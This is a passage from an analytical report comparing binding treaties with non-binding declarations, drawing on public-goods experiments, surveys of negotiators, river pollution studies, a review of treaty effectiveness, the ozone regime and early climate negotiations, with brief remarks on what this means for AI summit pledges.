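But a student playing for at most €38.50 decides alone, once, and about her own money, while a minister answers to voters and industries and may deal with the same foreign governments for decades. That long relationship could make governments' promises more reliable than the students'. Other differences could make them less reliable. The students could see exactly what everyone had given, in the same chips, while countries expressed their Paris pledges as total emissions, emissions relative to economic output, or cuts from projected emissions. Climate cooperation also needs more than five participants. And if only some countries burn less fossil fuel, its price falls and the rest may burn more.

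Nobody knows how these errors combine, so the experiments are better evidence of how a mechanism works than of how large its effect would be among governments. The mechanism itself may also vary with the people involved. Dannenberg and Martinsson ran public-goods experiments with members of forest user groups in Ethiopia and Nepal, who had long depended on each other, and found that non-binding agreements had only a weak effect.

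### Whether voters care about a broken pledge

These games leave out the public. A government might keep a promise because breaking it would be unpopular at home, and foreign criticism might make breaking it even more unpopular. Tingley and Tomz tested this in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* with four survey experiments on American adults.

In the main experiment, 2,884 people read about a future in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25 percent. Each was randomly assigned to read that the government had then passed no new laws, laws that cut emissions by 5 percent, or laws that cut them by the full 25 percent. Half also read that many countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself. All participants then said whether they approved of what the government had done overall.

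| | No foreign criticism | Foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 17% approve | 16% approve |
| 5 percent cut | 64% approve | 42% approve |
| 25 percent cut | 73% approve | 70% approve |

Without criticism, a government that did a fifth of what it had promised won most of the approval it could get. Keeping the whole promise added only nine points, which is a poor incentive to do so. If foreign governments criticised the United States only when it fell short, keeping the whole promise would add about thirty points. Criticism made little difference when the government had kept its promise, or when it had done nothing, probably because people already disapproved of doing nothing.

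A government can also recover some of the lost approval by answering its critics. When it apologised and promised to do more, the loss of approval for the 5 percent cut shrank from 22 points to 8. Telling other countries not to meddle reduced the loss only to 16 points. Tingley and Tomz doubt that an apology would keep working if no further cuts followed. Foreign criticism lowered approval of the partial cut among both Democrats and Republicans, though Democrats were more receptive to it. Whether the critics were allies made no clear difference.

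These figures probably overstate the effect of real criticism. Everyone in the shaming groups had just read the criticism, while many citizens would never hear of it. The scenario was also unusually clear because it gave both the pledge and the result as percentages. It would be harder to shame a government over a vague declaration, so more precise declarations may have more influence at home.

### What the people who write the pledges expect

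Surveys of negotiators don't use students as stand-ins for diplomats, but they collect opinions rather than observed behaviour. UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?* describes a study by David Victor, Marcel Lumkowsky and Astrid Dannenberg, who asked more than 800 diplomats and scientists how ambitious national climate pledges were and how likely governments were to keep them. The experts considered Europe's pledges the most ambitious and credible. China, Australia, South Africa and India came next for credibility, and the United States and Brazil came last.

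The experts rated the countries with the boldest pledges as the most likely to keep them. If they are right, voluntary pledges can be both ambitious and credible. But this result holds only when ambition is the experts' own rating of a pledge against what the country can afford. When the researchers instead used an independent estimate of what each country would have to do to limit warming to 1.5 °C, more ambitious pledges had lower credibility ratings. The same experts rated both ambition and credibility, so a good opinion of a country could have raised both scores. They also answered in 2020 and early 2021, long before anyone could know whether governments would meet their 2030 targets.

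The same research group later surveyed climate negotiators about which kinds of criticism work. According to KPBS (2023), the negotiators thought that non-governmental organisations would shame governments more effectively than other governments would, and that the countries with the most at stake would be the most responsive. Emily Carlton, a co-author of the paper, called naming and shaming "the best that we can do". The negotiators' view does not contradict Tingley and Tomz, who varied which foreign countries did the criticising but did not test non-governmental critics.

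The group also asked about trade measures tied to climate performance. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* reports that people in rich countries with strong institutions, especially in Europe, were the most likely to see these measures as legitimate and useful. People elsewhere were more worried that the measures would damage cooperation. If the earlier credibility ratings are right, the countries where support for enforcement is strongest may also be those that least need it.

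For *Strategic objectives underpin national climate pledges*, Fransen and Meckling (2026) interviewed 40 policymakers and experts who had worked on their countries' pledges, including ministers and heads of delegation. The interviewees described several reasons to make a pledge bolder, such as attracting climate finance, gaining status, setting an example and encouraging action at home. But officials who worried that missing a target would damage their credibility chose one they could reach, much as Downs and colleagues would expect.

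This and the finding that bold pledges are credible can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The survey compared countries with each other, while the interviews were about the choice each country faced. A country with a capable government can promise more than one with a weak government and still be more likely to deliver, even though either country becomes less likely to deliver if it promises more.

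Fransen and Meckling also expected democracies to care more about credibility, since voters can punish a broken promise. In their small sample they found the reverse. The interviews suggest that turnover in office may explain this. An official from a one-party state expected the same government to be in power in 2050, whereas an interviewee from a democracy said that the president did not expect to answer for a 2030 target. But turnover can be a reason to make a pledge. Some Costa Rican officials expected the next administration to take a different approach to climate policy and saw no chance of passing a law in time, so they put their commitments into the country's international pledge to give those commitments some protection.

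## Statistical studies: whether binding agreements do better than non-binding ones

Statistical studies look at what governments have done, but researchers can't assign governments to agreements the way an experimenter assigns players to groups. Governments choose which agreements to join and whether to make them binding.

Compliance records can mislead because countries choose whether to sign. Suppose 100 countries are invited to promise a 10 percent cut in some pollutant. Forty-five already plan to make that cut because a cleaner process has become cheaper, and the other 55 plan no cut. All 45 planners sign, along with 5 others that want the good publicity. Every country then does what it had already planned to do. Compliance among the 50 signatories is 90 percent, while none of the 50 countries that stayed out makes the cut. The 45 countries would have made the same cuts without the agreement,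 so the gap between 90 percent and zero does not show that the agreement worked.

Now suppose all 100 countries sign, and signing persuades 15 of the 55 reluctant ones to make the cut. Compliance is only 60 percent, but this agreement changed what 15 countries did.

The countries that stayed out are a poor guide to what the signatories would have done without the agreement, because the two groups differ in a way that affects how they act. Comparing each country before and after it signed is better, but this fails if countries tend to sign when they are about to act anyway.

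### Scoring summit promises

The best-known attempt to measure compliance with summit declarations comes from the G7 and G20 Research Groups at the University of Toronto. The G7 is a group of rich democracies, and the G20 is a larger group that includes China, India and Brazil. After each summit, the researchers select priority commitments from the leaders' texts and check what each member did about them before the next summit. A member scores +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The researchers then convert the average to a percentage, with −1 as 0 percent and +1 as 100 percent. Over the years, the averages have been roughly 75 percent for the G7 and a little lower for the G20.

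A score of 75 percent can mean that members kept three out of four promises, or that they kept half of their promises in full and made partial progress on the rest. If every member made partial progress on everything and finished nothing, the group would score 50 percent.

Members of these groups do not choose whether to join each declaration, but they do write the promises, so critics of the scores suspect that leaders do well partly because they set themselves easy tasks. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, observe that commitments in joint statements and communiqués tend to be too general to raise questions of compliance, though some of the more than 800 American ones they collected contained concrete and measurable pledges.

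Critics also think the scoring is generous. The researchers look at the period between two summits, so a government can earn credit for a new programme before anyone knows whether it works. For a long-term promise, such as the G20's pledge to phase out inefficient fossil-fuel subsidies, a good score may mean only that a government took a step that year.

These criticisms have some reasonable replies. The researchers publish the evidence behind their scores and invite comments on drafts, so anyone who finds the coding too lenient can redo it. Selecting priority commitments keeps the most trivial ones from raising the average. Even inflated scores can be useful for comparisons. If promises with a deadline score higher than those without one, and the scorers are equally lenient towards both, leniency doesn't explain the gap.

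None of these replies answers the objection that the scores lack any comparison with what governments would have done anyway.

### Treaties and declarations on European rivers

Köppel and Sprinz (2019), in *Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?*, measured pollution instead of scoring compliance. They studied rivers that flow from one European country into another. Cooperation is hard in these cases because the upstream country pays for the cleaning while the downstream country enjoys much of the benefit. They measured how much oxygen microbes use in five days as they break down organic matter in a water sample. The figure is 1 to 2 milligrams per litre in a fairly clean river and above 5 in a fairly polluted one. Most of this pollution comes from untreated or poorly treated sewage, which governments can reduce by building treatment plants, but these are expensive.

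Köppel and Sprinz studied 15 binding and 9 non-binding agreements, using only measurements from within 5 kilometres of a border. They concentrated on 1990 to 2007 because few of the agreements existed earlier.

Köppel and Sprinz tested whether pollution fell more at border crossings with an agreement than it did elsewhere in the same years, a method economists call difference-in-differences. European rivers were getting cleaner in general, even where no agreement applied, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited agreements with that wider trend. The study also adjusted for the river's flow and temperature, and for population density, wealth, democracy, trade and European Union membership.

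They found that binding agreements reduced pollution by about 26 percent, with a plausible range of 12 to 38 percent. The estimated effect of non-binding agreements was almost exactly zero, with a range from 9 percent less pollution to 11 percent more. (Köppel and Sprinz report their estimates in logarithms. The percentages here are conversions that assume natural logarithms, and the ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.)

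This is the most direct statistical evidence that legal form matters, and it counts against the case for declarations. The result held when Köppel and Sprinz left out the Danube, when they looked only at the Danube, when they changed the period, and when they allowed for correlation between measurements from the same river basin or pair of countries.

They also asked whether an agreement's content mattered. They sorted agreements by precision, which in their scheme included how demanding the duties were, and by delegation, which covered monitoring and dispute settlement.

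| Type of agreement | Estimated change in pollution | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Binding, high precision and delegation | −30% | −47% to −6% |
| Binding, low precision and delegation | −17% | −38% to +12% |
| Non-binding, high precision and delegation | −12% | −38% to +25% |
| Non-binding, low precision and delegation | −4% | −22% to +19% |

Köppel and Sprinz conclude that precise, well-monitored treaties do better than any other combination. The estimates fall in that order, but the ranges overlap so much that the third row could easily match the first. Their data are too limited to show whether a demanding declaration with good monitoring would do worse than a treaty with the same content, the comparison that matters most for anyone designing a declaration.

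The first row is also less certain than it looks. All of its cases come from the Danube basin, and when Köppel and Sprinz compared the Danube alone with unregulated rivers, they could not distinguish the effect of these treaties from zero. When they adjusted for the building of treatment plants in another check, the estimate for precise, well-monitored treaties became strongly negative. They attribute this to missing data, since the check excluded nearly half their observations. The adjustment is odd in any case, because building treatment plants is one of the main ways an agreement could clean up a river.

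A more basic problem is that the method controls for lasting differences between rivers but not for changes in a government's priorities. If a government decides to clean up its rivers and then looks for a treaty to sign, the water will improve after the signature even if the treaty contributed nothing. This is a real concern after 1990, when the formerly communist countries were rebuilding their economies and preparing to join the European Union, which had its own binding rules on waste water. Köppel and Sprinz adjusted for EU membership and were surprised to find that it had no benefit or was associated with worse water, but that adjustment cannot capture everything a country did before it joined.

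Politics may also affect the measurements. The data came from the European Environment Agency, which relies on what governments choose to collect. Beck, Bernauer and Kalbhenn (2014) therefore investigated, in *Biases in International Environmental Datasets*, whether political and economic factors distort the agency's river data. Such a bias would matter here if governments that signed treaties also changed where or how often they took samples.

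Other work on rivers suggests that legal form is at most part of the explanation. *Do Regional Environmental Agreements* (Conte Grand) used data from around the world for 1979 to 1990 and found that more specific water treaties had a larger effect on pollution. *International agreement design and the moderating role of domestic bureaucratic quality* (Karreth and Tir, 2018) argues that river agreements produce cooperation only to the extent that the member countries have capable bureaucracies.

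Köppel and Sprinz acknowledge that earlier research was divided. One study from 2006 found that more legalised institutions were more effective. Another, from 2011, found that binding rules improved compliance only slightly, while non-binding ones did more to solve the problem. In 1998, David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff argued that soft law had done more than treaties to change behaviour. Köppel and Sprinz suggest that the studies may disagree because theirs measured the state of the environment, while most others measured conduct. That may be right, but if a declaration changed conduct without making the river cleaner, the change was either the wrong kind or too small.

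### What 224 studies found about treaties

Treaties may perform poorly even if they outperform declarations. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 review by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, states its main conclusion in its title. Over ten years, according to Steven Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that had tried to quantify a treaty's effect. Only 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. The team's plan, published beforehand in *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, already included comparisons by policy field and type of enforcement, which makes it less likely that they hunted for striking patterns after seeing the results.

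Trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and some seem to have done harm. The worst results were for the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them. If so, the selection effect is reversed, because the treaty attracts some of the governments least likely to keep it.

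Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature under the drafters' control that seemed to help. Enforcement here meant a specific penalty that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose, such as a financial sanction or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. This fits the Washington Naval Treaty, where detecting violations achieved little because nobody acted on them. The finding is discouraging for declarations, which can include reporting and peer review much more easily than penalties.

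Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that enforcement made no difference for trade and finance treaties. Perhaps these treaties need it less, because trading partners can retaliate on their own and domestic exporters have a strong interest in keeping foreign markets open. The estimate for other fields may also overstate the effect of enforcement, since governments are more willing to accept penalties for breaking promises they expect to keep.

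The timing of the effects is more encouraging for declarations. Studies that measured a treaty's impact from signing found larger effects than those that measured it from ratification or from the date it gained legal force. Poirier and Hoffman think much of the effect may come from the negotiation itself, which brings officials together and attracts public attention. Summits do this too, and governments negotiate and sign declarations without the later legal steps. But the same pattern would appear if, as in the invented example, governments sign when they have already decided to act. Their conduct would then improve around the time of signing whether or not the negotiations persuaded anyone.

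The averages do not show how large the effects were. To combine studies of subjects as different as child labour and trade flows, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance. Poirier and Hoffman accept that some treaties may have worked without anyone having studied them well enough to show it. A field with no measurable effect overall can also contain successes that failures cancel out.

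These findings are about binding treaties. They undermine the idea that legal form alone makes an agreement work, and therefore the assumption that the AI pledges would have worked as a treaty. The review did not compare treaties with declarations, so it does not show that declarations would have done any better.

Many non-binding agreements have failed. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports interviews in four high-income countries about a voluntary code on hiring health workers from abroad. Eleven months after the World Health Organization adopted the code, most interviewees said it had not significantly changed policy in their countries, and after four years they gave much the same answer. The researchers explained the failure using conditions that Hoffman and a colleague had proposed for treaties. Under these conditions, an agreement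 needs to suit the participants' interests, have institutions that promote compliance or penalise departures, and have well-funded groups that push governments to carry it out. A non-binding declaration can meet more of these conditions than a treaty does.

### Why governments choose one form or the other

Bradley and colleagues show how common non-binding agreements have become. No American government office kept a full list of them, so the researchers built two databases, partly by filing freedom of information requests and suing three departments that were slow to respond. Together the databases hold more than 3,000 non-binding agreements from about three decades, and the true total is higher. Binding agreements have declined. Bill Clinton's administration sent about 23 treaties a year to the Senate, Barack Obama's about 5, and Joe Biden's had sent 3 in total by the end of 2022. Executive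 agreements, which are binding but do not need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, fell from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama. The researchers also questioned experts and officials from more than a dozen other countries, many of which had seen a similar shift, though the evidence for them is much less detailed.

Governments also use non-binding agreements for important matters. Defence was the most common subject of the American joint statements, as it was for binding executive agreements, and the other subjects ranked in broadly similar order. The 2020 agreement with the Taliban on withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan was also non-binding. The United States still had a stronger reason to comply than most treaties provide, because by Biden's later account the Taliban would probably have attacked American soldiers if the United States had missed the final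 deadline.

The officials whom Bradley and colleagues interviewed gave several reasons for choosing binding or non-binding agreements, and these reasons make statistical comparisons of the two hard to interpret. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency said that the agency usually prefers non-binding agreements because its funding might be cut. Agreements made non-binding for that reason will fail more often than binding ones even if legal form has no effect. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that her office prefers binding agreements because they put more emphasis on the commitment, so the agreements that officials care about most may be the binding ones. Both preferences would make binding agreements look more effective than they are.

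Other reasons have the opposite effect. Governments may see no need for a treaty when their interests already coincide, and a declaration will then have an excellent record even though it did little to produce the results. A president may also choose a non-binding text for an important agreement that is popular abroad but that the Senate would reject. John Kerry, Obama's secretary of state, told Congress that the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore". Such agreements can be deep and carefully monitored, and they lack legal force more because of domestic politics than because of any lack of ambition.

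A fair test would randomly assign finished agreements to be signed as treaties or as declarations, but no study does this, and no government would agree to it. The river study still gives some reason to expect more from a treaty than from a declaration on the same problem. The treaty review gives a strong reason not to expect much from treaties that lack penalties, except in trade and finance. Neither supports the claim that a declaration must fail because it lacks legal force.

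These studies also don't cover whether an agreement survives a change of government. The American evidence is mixed. The United States abandoned the Iran deal in 2018, under a new president. In the early 1900s, William Howard Taft, then secretary of war, described an arrangement over who governed the cities at the two ends of the Panama Canal as temporary and "revocable at will", but later administrations continued to observe it, according to Bradley and colleagues.

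## Ozone: a case with binding law from early on

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and damage crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would drift up to the ozone, break apart and release chlorine that destroys it. Governments have since ended nearly all production of CFCs for these uses. They adopted several non-binding texts along the way, but a binding treaty already required cuts when they made their most important non-binding promise. Ozone is therefore a weaker example of summit declarations growing into law.

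### From a research plan to required cuts

In March 1977 representatives of 32 countries met in Washington and adopted the World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer. *Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer*, a history from NOAA, the American government's ocean and atmosphere agency, describes it as a 21-point research plan. It covered measurements of ozone and sunlight and studies of how ozone loss affects health. Those present were experts, according to the heading of the United Nations Environment Programme's *World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer* (1981). The plan was non-binding, and a research plan was much easier to accept than a promise to use fewer CFCs.

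Some governments went further on their own. The United States banned CFCs as propellants in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden also restricted them. These restrictions were fairly cheap because manufacturers could use other propellants or sell pumps and roll-on sticks. The European Community capped production capacity and made a smaller cut in aerosol use.

Governments began talks on a convention in 1981 and adopted it in Vienna in March 1985. It was binding but mainly encouraged research, monitoring and information sharing, according to *Vienna Convention*, a summary by Turkey's Directorate of Climate Change. The convention's preamble, in DIPublico's *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, mentions the World Plan of Action and the precautions countries had already taken. The plan therefore had some influence on the treaty, at least on its research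 agenda, although UNEP organised both and might have pursued a convention anyway.

Negotiators had also hoped to agree on cuts in Vienna. The United States and its allies wanted other countries to restrict aerosols, while the European Community wanted them to cap production capacity. Each side proposed the rule its own industry already followed, so the dispute was closer to the Battle of the Sexes than to the prisoner's dilemma. The negotiators settled for a non-binding resolution that asked UNEP to continue the talks and to call a conference on a protocol, if possible in 1987. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

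The conference took place on schedule, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Its parties had to hold CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut them by 20 percent from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. They also had to freeze halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could delay each step by ten years.

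### What Helsinki promised and London made law

The protocol became legally binding on 1 January 1989, and its parties held their first meeting in Helsinki that May. By then the cuts it required looked far too small. Robert Watson, an American atmospheric scientist, told the meeting that negotiators in Montreal had not known what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Researchers had since established that CFCs and halons were a primary cause, and had found winter ozone losses of 4 to 7 percent over much of the northern hemisphere. UNEP's *Report of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1989) records Watson's prediction that chlorine in the air, then about 3 parts per billion, would rise above 6 within a few decades even if every country carried out the protocol.

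Chlorine could keep increasing after a 50 percent cut because CFCs last for decades or longer. Suppose the air holds 100 units of a gas, 1 unit breaks down each year, and leaks add 5. The total grows by 4 units a year. If leaks fall by half, to 2.5 units, the total still grows by 1.5. So the ozone hole could have persisted even if every party complied fully with the treaty, much as whales disappeared while the whaling countries kept to their quotas.

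On 2 May 1989, governments adopted a non-binding declaration in which they agreed to phase out the CFCs in the Montreal Protocol "as soon as possible but not later than the year 2000" (Ozone Secretariat, *Helsinki Declaration on the protection of the ozone layer*, 1989). In June 1990, at their second meeting, in London, the parties wrote that date into the protocol.

| | Montreal, 1987 (binding) | Helsinki, 1989 (non-binding) | London, 1990 (binding) |
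|---|---|---|---|
| Original CFCs | 50% cut from mid-1998 | Phase-out by 2000 at the latest | Phase-out by 2000 |
| Halons | Freeze from 1992 | Phase-out "as soon as feasible" | Phase-out by 2000, except essential uses |
| Carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform | No limits | Covered only by a promise to reduce other significant chemicals | Phase-out by 2000 and 2005 |
| Help for developing countries | Ten-year delay and general promises of aid | "Seek to develop appropriate funding mechanisms" | A dedicated fund |

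(The deadlines are those for industrial countries.) This is among the clearest cases of a declaration followed by binding law. The declaration was precise about CFCs and went well beyond what the treaty required. Its main promise became a legal duty about fourteen months later.

### Whether Helsinki caused the phase-out

Much of the change was under way before the Helsinki meeting. The chairman of a London conference earlier in 1989, attended by 123 countries, reported general acceptance that the world would ultimately have to eliminate CFCs and halons. The European Community had already called for an end to CFCs by the close of the century, and a British minister told Parliament that the Helsinki meeting had endorsed this call (Hansard, 1989). Finland's president told the meeting that his country would stop using CFCs by 1998. In his closing speech, *The Milestone of Helsinki*, UNEP's director,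 Mostafa Tolba (1989), credited new science and public alarm: "Our journey has been quickened by recent scientific evidence."

The treaty's calendar also meant that the parties could not have tightened the law in Helsinki, even if they had all wanted to. The protocol required a first review of the cuts in 1990, and a party that wanted to change them had to circulate its proposal six months before a meeting. The parties only took note of the declaration, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision I/15*. In separate decisions under the protocol, they set up four expert panels, and a working group to draft amendments and work out how to fund help for developing countries.

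Still, the declaration may have contributed two things. One was a stricter target. Most delegations that week supported a cut of at least 85 percent, but only several of them said that a complete phase-out by the end of the century would be necessary. A common text calling for a complete phase-out could have made it awkward to settle for 85 percent a year later. (It's also possible that the other delegations were happy with a phase-out and simply had not said so.)

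The declaration also had wider support than the protocol. Only 31 of the countries at the meeting, along with the European Community, had joined the protocol. Another 51 came as observers, including China, India, Brazil and South Korea. They could not vote on the treaty, but they could adopt the declaration, which committed the participants to look for money to help poorer countries switch. Tolba told the delegates that they had agreed to establish a funding mechanism, but the declaration committed them only to seek one. This difference mattered in the spring of 1990, when the American government opposed new money for such a fund. It gave way only shortly before the London meeting, under pressure from allies, Congress and industry. Critics of the American position could quote the declaration, but it had not settled whether there would be new money.

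The parties would probably still have made deep cuts in 1990 without the Helsinki declaration, because the review, the science and the European position would have been the same. The declaration seems mainly to have announced cuts that were already coming, though it may have made them somewhat larger and brought in more countries.

A similar sequence followed almost at once. In London, thirteen countries thought the new deadline too slow and pledged to phase out CFCs by 1997, as the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. In 1992, again after alarming new measurements, the parties moved the binding deadline for industrial countries to 1996, earlier than the thirteen had promised. David Doniger, a lawyer with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, said in London that governments were "focusing on the symbolism of the end date" and had missed a chance to keep several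 billion pounds of CFCs out of the air through earlier cuts. The same criticism applies to any declaration with a distant deadline and no interim steps.

### Why the protocol held

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, the American firm DuPont, made about a quarter. Governments could therefore control the supply at a few factories and ports instead of regulating everyone who owned a refrigerator. Each party had to report its yearly production, imports and exports, but the parties let governments keep commercially sensitive figures confidential, despite objections from the Soviet Union, Norway and others.

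Companies could also develop substitutes for CFCs. Some were not yet available in 1987, and many would cost more than CFCs, so companies had little reason to invest in them unless they expected the law to restrict CFCs. Once governments had set a limit, producers knew there would be a market for substitutes. As substitutes improved, deeper cuts in CFCs became cheaper and governments accepted them more readily. In the two-state game, the treaty helped lower the cost of restraint after the players had begun to restrain themselves.

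Cheaper restraint would not have been enough if production had simply moved abroad. Suppose only some countries cut back. CFC users in those countries could import from the others, and factories could relocate to serve them. The parties dealt with this through trade:

1. From 1990 they had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside the protocol.
2. They later restricted exports of the chemicals to those countries.
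3. They also agreed to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to ban imports of these from outsiders.

Each new member increased the trade a country risked losing by staying out. A refrigerator exporter such as South Korea could have ignored a treaty among ten small countries, but once the United States, Japan and the European Community had joined, staying out meant risking its largest markets. The trade restrictions therefore worked partly as a threat, and the parties rarely needed to use them against a major economy.

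Trade restrictions alone would have been unfair to poorer countries, which had done little to cause the problem. The Multilateral Fund, which governments created in London, pays the additional cost of switching to other chemicals and equipment. It began with $160 million for three years and the prospect of $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The parties still support the fund. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, they agreed its budget for 2027 to 2029, according to Tehran Times' *MOP38*.

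Finally, the parties could change the cuts without negotiating a new treaty. Expert panels review the science, technology and economics at least every four years. The parties can then tighten the limits on any chemical already in the protocol, and this "adjustment" binds all of them automatically. If they can't reach consensus, a large enough majority can pass an adjustment that also binds the parties that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Helsinki's promise became law so quickly mainly because the CFC phase-out agreed in London was an adjustment, which no parliament had to approve.

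These features also depended on each other. The fund and the trade restrictions on non-members both encouraged countries to join, and the reviews would have achieved little if companies had not found substitutes. Because the features operated together, the ozone case can't show how much each contributed.

### Why the United States and DuPont supported a treaty

The United States pressed for strong limits, and its largest producer eventually supported them. Their reasons matter because if both had acted only because they expected to profit from the treaty, the ozone case would be little evidence about cooperation in harder cases.

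DuPont probably had no settled plan to profit from a ban on CFCs, although a commercial explanation is popular. The company had researched substitutes, and CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. A worldwide limit would create demand for more expensive replacements and prevent foreign rivals from selling the old chemicals cheaply. But DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 and resumed only in 1986. In early March 1988, after the protocol was signed, it also refused a request from three American senators to stop making CFCs.

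Less than three weeks later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs after all. In the meantime, an international panel led by NASA had reported ozone losses well beyond Antarctica. The timing is good evidence that science changed the company's position on a full phase-out. These findings can't explain why DuPont accepted some international limits in 1986, or why governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFCs by half, because both decisions came before scientists had established the cause of the ozone hole.

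Fear of domestic regulation explains the earlier decisions better. American firms had already lost most of their aerosol market to the 1978 ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council then sued the Environmental Protection Agency to make it regulate the remaining uses, and the settlement set a deadline for the agency's decision. A purely American rule would not have bound foreign competitors, so producers had reason to prefer an international one. The American government also had reason to make the cuts, because the agency estimated that their health benefits would justify them even if the United States acted alone. A country in that position has no incentive to cheat, though it still gains if others join.

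Commercial advantage probably made the change tolerable for DuPont, but domestic regulation had more to do with its support for a treaty, and the science had more to do with its decision to give up CFCs entirely. A declaration was not the decisive pressure in either case.

### Membership and recovery

The protocol took legal effect with 29 countries and the European Community as parties, according to a UNEP text reproduced by SoE Townsville, an Australian site on the local environment. Today every country is a party. Worldwide production of ozone-depleting substances fell from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 80,000 in 2006 and 23,000 in 2016, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Around 2000, however, UNEP was warning of illegal trade and of countries that had missed their targets.

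If current policies remain in place, ozone should return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, and researchers already expect the Antarctic hole to recover in the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979, but the Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica. Paul Newman, NASA's former ozone research leader, estimated that the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their peak.

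The protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, and this is slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Governments allowed the exemption because they assumed that only 0.5 percent of these chemicals would escape and that this use would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, by Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), questions that assumption. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), they found that this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent now escapes. They estimate that this could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. So even a binding treaty with excellent compliance can have gaps, though here the parties have a regular procedure for closing them.

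### How far the precedent reaches

The ozone case shows that a non-binding text can be more ambitious than existing law and that the law can quickly be changed to match it. But the Helsinki Declaration built on an existing treaty. In Vienna and Montreal, governments had already created a forum, chosen a legal form and agreed to limit production and consumption, so the declaration's signatories mostly needed to change the numerical limits.

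A summit declaration without such a treaty is more like the 1977 World Plan of Action, which came eight years before a binding convention and ten years before any required cuts. The intervening years saw national bans, further research and a failed attempt to agree on a protocol. The 1985 resolution is a better model for governments that can't yet agree on substance, because it set a task, a host and a target date, which negotiators met. But it accompanied a treaty that the same governments had just adopted, and the discovery of the ozone hole unexpectedly made the talks more urgent.

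Governments tried to repeat the sequence for climate with much less success, so the ozone case can't be treated as typical. The AI summits began without anything comparable to the Montreal Protocol. The Council of Europe has a binding convention on AI, but the summits have no power to tighten it. Even if governments at an AI summit made a promise as precise as the one in Helsinki, they would still have to negotiate a treaty like the one the Helsinki signatories already had.

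## Climate: from the declarations of 1988 to the Paris Agreement and after

Climate negotiators set out to repeat the ozone sequence, and within ten years they too had a framework convention and a protocol with binding cuts. But the United States never joined the protocol, and Canada later left it. From 2009 governments relied increasingly on voluntary pledges, which became the basis of the Paris Agreement. That treaty binds countries to procedures but lets them choose their own targets.

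Climate change was also a harder problem than ozone depletion, because carbon dioxide (CO2) comes from almost every power station, vehicle and factory that burns coal, oil or gas.

| Text | Main aim for emissions | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto conference statement, 1988 | Cut CO2 by about 20% from 1988 levels by 2005 | None |
| Noordwijk Declaration, 1989 | Industrial countries stabilise CO2 "as soon as possible" | None |
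| Framework convention, 1992 | Industrial countries aim to return to 1990 levels by 2000 | Treaty, but with no binding limits |
| Berlin Mandate, 1995 | Order for talks on targets for industrial countries | Decision under the convention |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Industrial countries cut by about 5% from 1990 levels, on average, in 2008–2012 | Treaty with binding targets |
| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Each country names its own target for 2020 | None |
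| Cancun decisions, 2010 | Same targets, with more reporting and review | Decisions under the convention; targets not binding |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Each country sets its own target and renews it every five years | Treaty; procedures bind, targets do not |

### From Toronto to a protocol that lost participants

More than 300 scientists and policy makers from 46 countries met in Toronto in June 1988. Besides a 20 percent cut in CO2 emissions, they wanted a framework convention with protocols, and a levy on fossil fuels in industrial countries to help pay for a World Atmosphere Fund, according to an Asian Development Bank summary. Few could commit their governments to anything. Some governments, including Denmark's and Austria's, adopted the 20 percent goal at home, but world CO2 emissions from fossil fuels rose by roughly a third between 1988 and 2005.

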